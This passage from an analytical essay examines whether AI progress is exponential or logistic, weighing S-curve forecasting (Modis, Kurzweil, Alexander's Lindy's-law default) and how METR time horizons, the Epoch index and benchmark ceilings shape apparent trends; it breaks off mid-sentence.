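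Such a ceiling rises with the supply of chips, and revenue from better AI can buy more chips. This economic loop adds to the one inside the laboratory, so assuming a fixed supply is too pessimistic. But the economic loop is slower, and investment in AI can't outgrow the economy forever.

Some parts of AI development have more definite limits. Software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Similarly, if a process has two stages of equal cost, making one free only halves the total cost, and then all further progress depends on the other stage. If AI is good at improving only some stages, it may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", which ends when those stages make up little of the remaining cost.

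Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a similar pattern in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing AI agents that improve an algorithm to robots that pick apples from the lower branches. One test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that a further 1% takes about 16 hours of human work, and AI agents have so far contributed little. But METR started its test agents from an already highly optimised version with few easy improvements left to find, so the result is weak evidence of what AI could do for less studied parts of training.

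*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes several possible ceilings on AI. Even a perfect reasoner can't predict every chaotic system or do without experiments. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may fall short of other kinds of algorithm. Progress could also stop earlier because training data lack some kinds of information. The ceilings set by chips, algorithms and data could rise if researchers found a different approach, much as the ceilings on human populations rose when people found new ways to feed themselves. We don't know how high any of these ceilings is, so we can't use them to work out how much further AI can improve.

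Another limit applies to the speed of progress rather than its level. Each round of improvement takes time, from seconds for a change in the software around a model to months for a new training run and decades for a new way of making chips. AI could shorten many of these rounds, but probably not to nothing. If each round improves AI by the same percentage, growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter and becomes exponential once they reach their minimum length. Growth would then continue at that faster rate until it approached a ceiling.

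## The argument that every exponential becomes an S-curve

According to a popular argument, nothing physical can grow forever, so any exponential trend must be the early part of an S-curve, and AI progress will therefore flatten before it reaches a level that should worry anyone. But nobody knows how high the ceilings on AI are. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, finds the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" annoying, though he accepts that it is technically true.

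Growth has to stop somewhere. If world population kept growing by 0.9% a year, there would be more people than atoms in the Earth within about 10,000 years. Hardly anyone denies this, and Kurzweil doesn't, although critics often suggest he does. But a limit of one person per atom is about 10^40 times the present population, so it doesn't help forecast the next century.

### Modis's case for a nearby ceiling

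Modis makes the fullest version of the argument in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, which treats logistic growth as a law of nature. He applies it to anything that multiplies while competing for something limited, from rabbits in a fenced field to diseases, rumours and new products. He also believes that niches always fill completely under natural circumstances, so he thinks the early part of a curve can be used to forecast the rest.

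Modis then estimates how much growth remains. He judges that an exponential visibly separates from its S-curve when it is 15% higher. The S-curve has then reached 13% of its ceiling, so the quantity can still grow about sevenfold. He takes this as the latest position of Kurzweil's "knee". For the earliest position, he argues that a process below 10% of its final size can't seriously affect society, and compares it to a tree seedling that rabbits can still eat. He places the knees of his three examples, US oil production, transistors per chip and world population, at between 7% and 13% of their ceilings. That leaves room for at most 14-fold growth, which he considers too little for a singularity.

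The algebra is correct, but it applies only to a trend that has visibly begun to bend. A trend that still looks exponential could be at a tenth of its ceiling or at a millionth. The 10% threshold would settle this if it always held, but one of Modis's own fits contradicts it. Using population data from the time of Christ to 2000, he obtained a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which he regards as very uncertain. The six billion people alive in 2000 were about 0.3% of that ceiling, and they had surely affected society. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reports that a fit to the years since 1950 instead has population approaching stability at around 9 billion in 2040. The same method can therefore give ceilings for the same quantity that differ by more than a factor of 100.

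Modis makes a separate forecast from his list of historical milestones. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all the milestones are equally important. The change each one brings is then inversely proportional to the time until the next. He fits the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to these values, using each milestone's number in the list instead of its date.

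In 2012 the logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033, while an exponential fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update by Modis, points out that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. Modis (2022) still expected the next two around 2033 and 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as the milestone expected in 2033, ten years early, and moved the next one to 2050–2052.

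The exponential forecast clearly did worse, but the milestones don't yet show a slowdown. The gaps between the last six, from the Renaissance to AI, are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the falling half of the bell curve is entirely a forecast. The curve's peak has also moved, from the mid-1990s in the 2012 version to between the internet and AI in the newer one. Early logistic fits to simulated data similarly place the inflection point close to the time of the forecast.

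### Forecasts and excuses

Modis contradicts Kurzweil most directly on US GDP, which Kurzweil had presented as exponential. Modis fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to inflation-adjusted GDP and compared them by chi-square, which measures total error relative to the error expected from noise. The logistic fit better: it had a chi-square of 1,112, compared with 3,250 for the exponential. Modis concluded that the US economy had almost reached the midpoint of an S-curve and that growth would slow progressively from 2013.

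An extra constant nearly always improves a fit, but rarely by this much, so Modis has a good case that US output did not follow a single exponential. His case for the logistic is weaker. With about eighty yearly figures, a good fit would have a chi-square of about eighty, so if Modis estimated the noise correctly, his logistic fails this test too. Slower population growth also explains much of the bend without any ceiling, since American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for two centuries.

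US output rose by roughly a quarter between 2013 and 2023, compared with a fifth in the decade before, which included a deep recession. So the slowdown has not appeared, but ten years is a weak test. A logistic curve growing 2% a year at its midpoint gains 20% over the next decade, while steady 2% growth gains 22%.

Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, also fitted S-curves to output per person. He described Japan's output per person, in current prices, as having already completed its S-curve. Rising prices have since helped push it up again.

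Modis also declared the internet boom over too early. He predicted that the share of people online would level off within ten years at 72% in the United States, about 67% in the European Union and 33% elsewhere, and he expected a lull before any new wave of growth. By 2022, about two thirds of the world's people were online.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis estimates that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to historical data by 2007, and recalls that later data sometimes contradicted an excellent fit. This troubled him, because a law that reality can break "is not much of a law". He answers that the law holds only under natural circumstances, meaning the kinds of events that occurred while the data were accumulating. A rival's powerful new product counts as natural if rivals have launched such products before, but a nuclear war does not.

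The forecaster must also decide what is growing. In 2007 Modis thought Microsoft had filled about half of its niche, which meant that its yearly revenue was near its peak. He allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became a different "species". By 2025 its revenue was more than five times as high, before adjusting for inflation. Cloud computing may have made Microsoft a different species, but the exception can be used to explain any failed forecast afterwards, and nobody could have used it in 2007 to judge whether this one would fail.

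### One S-curve after another

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them, and integrated circuits later replaced separate transistors. The amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing at least exponentially throughout. Kurzweil estimates that the ultimate limit set by physics still leaves room for a trillions-fold improvement, about as much as computing has already achieved.

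So an exponential trend can be the middle of a long series of S-curves rather than the early part of a single one. If it is, evidence that the current technology is nearing its limit is not enough to show that the trend will slow.

The airspeed record shows such a series continuing and then ending. Propeller aircraft were close to their limit by 1939, when a Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h. Jets then took the record to about 3,500 km/h, where it has stood since 1976. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. An S-curve fitted to the propeller era could have correctly predicted the limit for propeller aircraft and still underestimated the eventual airspeed record by a factor of more than four.

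No faster generation of aircraft arrived after 1976. Alexander argues that nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop one. Faster flight was physically possible, since rocket planes had already flown about twice as fast in the 1960s. A forecaster who studied only engines would therefore have missed why the record stopped rising.

Modis replies to Kurzweil that a series of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. In his model, the individual curves last longest near the middle of the larger one and get shorter towards its end, so shrinking product lifetimes are a sign that a technology is nearing its ceiling. He applied this to Microsoft Windows. Because Vista and Windows 7 each lasted little more than half as long as Windows XP, he inferred that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then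 lasted six years, longer than XP.

One failed example doesn't refute the idea of a larger S-curve, which must eventually be true if growth can't continue forever. But a forecaster who uses this idea still needs to know a ceiling, now for the whole series of technologies, including those nobody has invented yet.

A weakness of Kurzweil's position is that a new growth process may not start in time to replace the old one. Modis calculated that growth follows the most regular wave if the new process is 3% complete when the old one reaches about 90%. Many transitions have been much slower. England's population stayed below its medieval ceiling for centuries before industrialisation raised that ceiling, and hominid brain size seems to have stayed level for about 800,000 years between two phases of growth. A series of S-curves can therefore look like a smooth exponential, have long plateaus between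 periods of growth, or stop altogether.

### Forecasts that bent too early, and trends that did bend

Even if a trend is following a single S-curve, it flattens below a given level only if its ceiling is below that level. Early data rarely show where the ceiling is, and the claim that every exponential becomes an S-curve doesn't help locate it.

Forecasters who guess when exponential growth will slow often guess too early. Alexander cites a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency. In edition after edition, the agency forecast that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. In 2009 it expected world solar capacity to rise from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, or 12% a year. Capacity grew about 40% a year instead and passed that level in 2016.

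The agency describes its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, not as forecasts. That is a reasonable defence of any one edition, but it is less convincing for a long run of editions that were all too low, because by then new policies and falling prices were part of the trend.

The United Nations made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. Alexander notes that it repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, while rates kept falling. In its 2008 projections, the UN assumed that every country would eventually move towards 1.85 births per woman. South Korea's rate was 0.72 in 2023. Alexander thinks the decline there may now have ended, but not yet in Colombia or Chile. Everyone knows that birth rates can't fall below zero, but this didn't help the UN predict when the decline would level off.

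Alexander's third example is a 2026 forecast of AI progress by a team from the Wharton business school. He chose all three to show the same kind of error, but examples of the opposite error are also easy to find. Population growth fell below von Foerster's hyperbola, and the milestones that an exponential implied for 2009, 2015 and 2018 never came. US deaths from car accidents rose exponentially at first, but from the mid-1920s they fluctuated around 24 a year per 100,000 people for about half a century, even though the number of cars kept growing.

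By his own account, Modis also predicted one bend early and correctly. When forecasts of the American AIDS epidemic ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, he fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and put the ceiling at 2.3% of all deaths. The share stopped growing near that level by about 1995, then fell as treatment improved. His explanation, that society had subconsciously regulated the disease, is hard to test, but his forecast was much better than the alarming ones.

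These lists don't provide a success rate for either kind of forecast. To get one, somebody would have to choose a large set of trends before knowing how they turned out, which neither Alexander nor Modis did.

### A default for trends nobody understands

When we are truly ignorant about a process, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, that it will probably last about as long again as it has so far. He gives the example of a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and passes one with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. It is very unlikely to erupt within the hour, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

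The rule follows if we assume that we are observing the process at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the process has lasted *a* years so far,

chance of lasting at least *x* more years = *a* / (*a* + *x*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 *a* is 7. The trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. It has a 50% chance of ending within seven years.

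Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly. Under this distribution, the trend has a 10% chance of lasting more than 63 further years and a 1% chance of lasting more than 693. Nobody should take those figures literally for AI, and Alexander admits he doesn't know what the distribution would mean there.

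The result also depends on when the trend began, which is a choice:

| Assumed start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 12.5% |
| 2018, GPT-1 | 8 | 20% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, the first models trained to reason at length | 2 | 50% |

"Ending" here means that the trend changes shape. It could change by speeding up, so the 22% is not the probability of a plateau.

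Lindy's law and Modis's knee imply very different amounts of future growth. Under Lindy's law, the median outcome is that a trend lasts as long again as it already has, which for an exponential means multiplying by the same factor again. A quantity that has grown a thousandfold would therefore have a median of another thousandfold to go. Modis's rule allows between 7-fold and 14-fold, however much the quantity has already grown. The two agree only for a trend that has grown about tenfold so far.

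One objection to Lindy's law is that people start arguing about a trend when it becomes striking, not at a random moment, and this may happen more often at some stages of growth than at others. The rule also fails for anything that ages or uses up a fixed supply. For example, it would give a 90-year-old an even chance of living to 180. Similarly, each further year of growth on an S-curve leaves less room below the ceiling, whereas under Lindy's law it raises the expected remaining time for growth.

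On the usual estimates, world population growth had been accelerating for about 12,000 years by 1960. By Lindy's law, the chance of the acceleration ending within the next ten years was less than 0.1%. It ended that decade. A single failure can't refute a rule about probabilities, but anyone who knew that birth rates in rich countries had been falling since the nineteenth century had good reason to put the chance much higher.

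Alexander would agree, because he thinks knowledge of the mechanism should override the default, as it does in epidemic forecasts. A good engineer could have worked out the top speed of each type of aircraft engine, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next type.

Forecasters only partly understand AI in this sense. They know how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why models improve so predictably as they get larger. Alexander says that people who study the inputs closely think scaling can continue at its current pace for another few years, and might speed up after that if AI helps to improve itself. He asks anyone who predicts a plateau to offer a better model of those inputs or explain why they don't use Lindy's law.

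That is a fair demand, but it applies equally to people confident that the trend will continue, since the same default gives an even chance that it changes within seven years. Partial knowledge can also be useful. If a forecaster has good evidence that spending on AI can keep growing at its present rate for only four more years, that is a better reason to expect a slowdown around 2030 than either the slogan or Lindy's law. The forecaster would still have to estimate how much algorithmic progress could make up for slower growth in spending.

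## How the choice of measure shapes an AI trend

Brain size is measured in millilitres, population in people and output in dollars. Two litres is twice as much as one litre, whoever measures it. AI capability has no such unit, so researchers build scales for it from test results. How they build those scales partly determines whether progress looks exponential or logistic.

The same steady improvement in AI can produce an exponential curve, a straight line or an S-curve, depending on the measure. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, and scores on single benchmarks usually follow an S-curve. But the commentator Hanania quotes a critic who lists the time horizon, the index and a set of research-engineering tests as all showing exponential growth.

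### Scores that stop at 100%

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions released in 2023. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, by the blogger splained, points out that scores on it had risen from about 12% to about 94% by early 2026. An exponential curve fitted to those scores was too high for each of the latest eight models, and an S-curve fits better. Another exponential was fitted to five results on GDPval, which compares AI work on professional tasks with that of human experts. That curve doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026, which is impossible for a measure of how often AI beats the experts.

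The blogger concludes that these charts are evidence of logistic, slowing improvement in AI. The charts are good evidence against exponential growth in the scores, but they are no evidence of a limit to AI ability, because the test itself has a maximum score. An adult who gets full marks on a spelling test for ten-year-olds can usually spell harder words too.

Gains in the score also have to shrink as it approaches the maximum. Going from 50% to 73% multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, and so does going from 88% to 95%, but the first adds 23 points and the second only 7. If models keep multiplying their odds at a steady pace, their scores follow an S-shaped curve.

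Designers also choose where a benchmark starts. In a METR note (2026), one of the time-horizon method's main authors explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one to two years. Scores on such a test start near zero and can approach the maximum within a few years, even if ability rises at a steady pace.

### How the index and the time horizon are built

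Epoch AI gets around the maximum by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. For a model of capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D, it assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit the whole table of scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough to compare them. Once models have nearly mastered one benchmark, harder ones can still distinguish between them, so the index has no upper limit.

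The zero point and unit size of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version of the scale and scores about 150 on the present one. By Epoch's estimates, the best score on the present scale has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

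METR starts from human working time instead. Its suite has 228 tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering problems and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. Two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the steps. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits

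ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The constant β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are even when log₂ t equals α/β, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. These are human working times, and AI usually does the same work much faster.

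Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for its horizon at 50% success, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The two horizons imply that the model's odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. METR warns in its note, however, that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Both horizons come from a formula with only two constants, so a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

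The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Such data would be hard to get: METR estimates in its note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them.

### One improvement, several shapes

The table shows an invented series of models whose index score rises by 15 points every year. Their time horizon doubles with every five points, roughly the rule of thumb for 80% horizons that the technology writer Ramez Naam describes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Scores on both tests follow Epoch's formula with a = 2/15, where the difficulty is 130 for the easier test and 160 for the harder one.

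| Year | Index | Time horizon | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 115 | 8 minutes | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 130 | 64 minutes | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 145 | 8.5 hours | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 160 | 68 hours | 98% | 50% |

The index rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially and the score on the easier test follows an S-curve. In the last year, the models improve by 15 index points, as in every other year, but the score on the easier test barely moves while the score on the harder one jumps by 38 points. Someone who saw only one of the tests would think progress had stalled or taken off, depending on which test it was.

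Much the same is true of real figures. If the index rises 14 points a year and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to five points, the horizon should double about every four months, which is close to the recent pace of METR's series. So the index's straight line and the horizon's exponential are largely the same trend in different units, rather than two separate findings.

Trends also differ between measures because the measures use different mixes of tasks. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos, which seemed to break away from the trend on METR's chart, was close to the trend on the broader Epoch index. Mythos was unusually good at coding, which makes up much of METR's suite. The mix of tasks affects the length of the time horizons even more than their trend. By METR's method, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

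Comparing growth rate with size, the test used for population and output, doesn't work on the index because its zero point is arbitrary. A gain of 14 points a year on a score of 150 looks like 9% annual growth. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every capability and difficulty value, every predicted test score would stay the same, but the growth rate would be 28%. The time horizon has a true zero, so its growth rate is meaningful, but it is a rate of growth in task length.

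### Tenfold steps of different sizes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve that can rise steeply, rise gently or stay level, and fitted its shape to the data.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, tasks in that range are about equally hard, even though some take people ten times longer than others. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

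On held-back tasks, the flexible curve predicted success better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The two versions are nearly the same for the strongest models, so using the flexible curve hardly changes the recent end of the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their formula also gives each model an ability score without reference to minutes. Once rescaled, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track ability on an abstract scale better than it tracks the length of task a model can do.

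Extrapolating time horizons is uncertain because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relation between human completion time and difficulty for AI models stays straight beyond that. Horizons could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the models if the curve has another flat stretch, or stall while models improve as fast as before if it has a steep one. Attempts to use the relation in reverse have the same problem. For example, *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human completion times for new benchmarks from how AI models perform on them, but where the curve is flat, we can't tell a 3-minute task from a 20-minute one by a model's results.

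Measurement errors add to the uncertainty for long tasks. Three quarters of the tasks with measured human times take less than 1.3 hours, and most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. METR acknowledges in its note that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### Whether any vertical axis is the right one

Test results show which of two models does better and how often each succeeds, but not how much better one is. We can stretch one part of a capability scale and squeeze another without changing the models' ranking. Epoch's index has definite intervals only because Epoch assumes a particular S-shaped formula for every benchmark. Another S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

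The time horizon has real units, but treating it as proportional to capability gives strange results. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. On that assumption, this single update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings. GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which puts it about nine doublings behind Opus 4.5. Most people would find the logarithmic description more sensible, but intuition is the only reason to prefer it.

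Chess ratings raised the same difficulty in the debate about diminishing returns, since a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A similar choice of scale is harmless for earthquakes, because magnitude is based on the logarithm of energy, which is a physical quantity, and anyone can convert one into the other. Nobody has found a comparable underlying quantity for AI.

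The choice of scale doesn't affect claims about which model is better, when models first reached a given level, or how many months one company is behind another, but it does affect claims about acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A faster rise in the index is a real change in test results, but "twice as fast" also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

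The Epoch index and METR's horizon agree, but their agreement adds only a little evidence because both use a logistic formula and rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. Companies can also use such tasks for training. If those tasks exaggerate recent progress, they would exaggerate it on both charts.

### Units that people care about

If no axis measures capability itself, we can instead measure something that matters for its own sake, such as hours saved or money earned. A dollar scale has a true zero, and a dollar means the same at every point on it. People can also care whether a task costs $100 or $10,000 without having a theory of intelligence.

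METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the human below that budget and worse value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300 on the NanoGPT speedrun, where a 1% improvement by people cost about $2,500. A company might want to know whether an AI or a person is better value for its budget, but these results cover only one very specialised piece of work.

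Measurements in natural units, such as hours, can still be summarized in different ways. In early 2025 METR timed 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some of them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that the same data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". The first figure roughly describes a typical task, and the second describes the total time. The data are even consistent with AI having helped on most of the tasks, or on almost none.

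A task's price, or the time it takes a person, can also be a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with the models' success rate, and METR's note says its author still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time only weakly predicted AI success. Outside software, then, a time horizon may not summarise ability well even if every task's length is measured accurately.

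Doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI takes over. METR points out in its note that a model needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. An axis tied to hours or money is therefore best used for the question it was designed to answer, and its familiar units don't make it a scale of general capability.

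### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

In November 2026 Naam compared benchmark horizons with figures from AI companies' own work. He found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from the models' Epoch scores were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real research, and that the gap is growing.

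OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own, by task length, which allows a rough check. The horizons in this table come from fitting METR's formula to each month's two shares, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two ranges.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
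|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October result supports Naam's figure only as an order of magnitude. Both ranges are far above 16 minutes, and if the 35% were off by two points either way, the implied horizon could be anywhere from about 10 to 24 minutes. The 9-minute figure for Google is Naam's own. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

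The choice of threshold also makes a large difference here. Over the seven months, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the implied 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. Naam uses the 80% horizon and finds that AI performance on real work is falling further behind performance on the benchmarks. Someone using the 50% horizon could argue from the same four percentages that performance on real work is improving nearly as fast as on the benchmarks.

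Part of the gap between benchmark and company figures comes from whose speed is used to measure a task. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the code, while a specialist who knows it well can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. If OpenAI and Google measure tasks by their own researchers' speed, a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. Naam is right that this doesn't close them, but METR's range for Opus 4.5 extends to about four times its central estimate, so the remaining gaps are not much larger than the uncertainty in a single time-horizon estimate.

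Another part comes from extrapolation. Naam's comparison implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models, based on their index scores. The longest measured 80% horizon he mentions is four hours, for another company's model, Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

The tasks have also changed. OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If tasks of a given length also got harder, success rates understate how much the models improved. Success rates could overstate the improvement if researchers learned which jobs agents do well. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the increase, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad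 de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

In OpenAI's data, agents' success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Success rates differed by only 11 percentage points between the two ranges of task length. A single horizon for "research" averages over these different kinds of task, so it would change if researchers asked for more monitoring.

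Agents with a short 80% horizon can also be very useful. In an internal survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. In another, which Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. These are the opinions of company employees, but they show that a tool can fail often and still be very valuable if its failures are easy to notice and the work is easy to redo.

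Newer evidence from METR supports Naam on the difference between tests and messy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the time-horizon chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but that models were weaker where success depended on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

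The main disagreement is whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would reach any given level about 20 months after the benchmarks do. Naam accepts that exponential growth makes up such gaps quickly. But if the gap keeps widening, the delay isn't fixed, and benchmark trends can't be used to predict when research will be automated. OpenAI and Google could help settle this by running each new model on the same sample of past requests, so that changes in what researchers delegate don't affect the trend.

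## Curves fitted to AI progress and what later data showed

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted an exponential curve by plotting the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and drawing a straight line through the points. GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that takes people longer than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about 59 minutes. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), the horizon doubled about every seven months. On that trend it would reach a month of working time, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

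METR's exponential curve fitted the data closely, with an R² of 0.98. A straight line and a hyperbola both fitted much worse. METR also tried a sigmoid, whose inflection point came out far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR discussed the sigmoid only informally and gave no figures for how well it fitted. The high R² is also weak evidence that the growth is exponential, because the time horizons span such a wide range.

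### A doubling time that depends on the starting year

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more long tasks, gives very different doubling times depending on the year the data start. If the growth rate were constant, they would be about the same. The data in the last column below start with Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
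|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%. That would lengthen the shortest doubling time by only a few days.

A single exponential does not fit the whole record because the growth rate rose. The rate could have risen gradually, as under a hyperbolic law, or growth could have been exponential before and after a single jump in the rate around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The data since 2024 cover too short a time to show which happened, and a few unusually strong models could change the estimated growth rate a lot.

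### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

Ge and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton business school, argued in February 2026 that the same data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of METR's 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that absolute growth had already peaked. This is the Wharton forecast that Alexander cites as predicting a slowdown too early.

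Their explanation is that two technologies improved one after the other. Base models got better with more data and greater size until further scaling became too expensive. Then, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, companies trained models to reason, and capabilities kept growing. A second model in the paper describes this as

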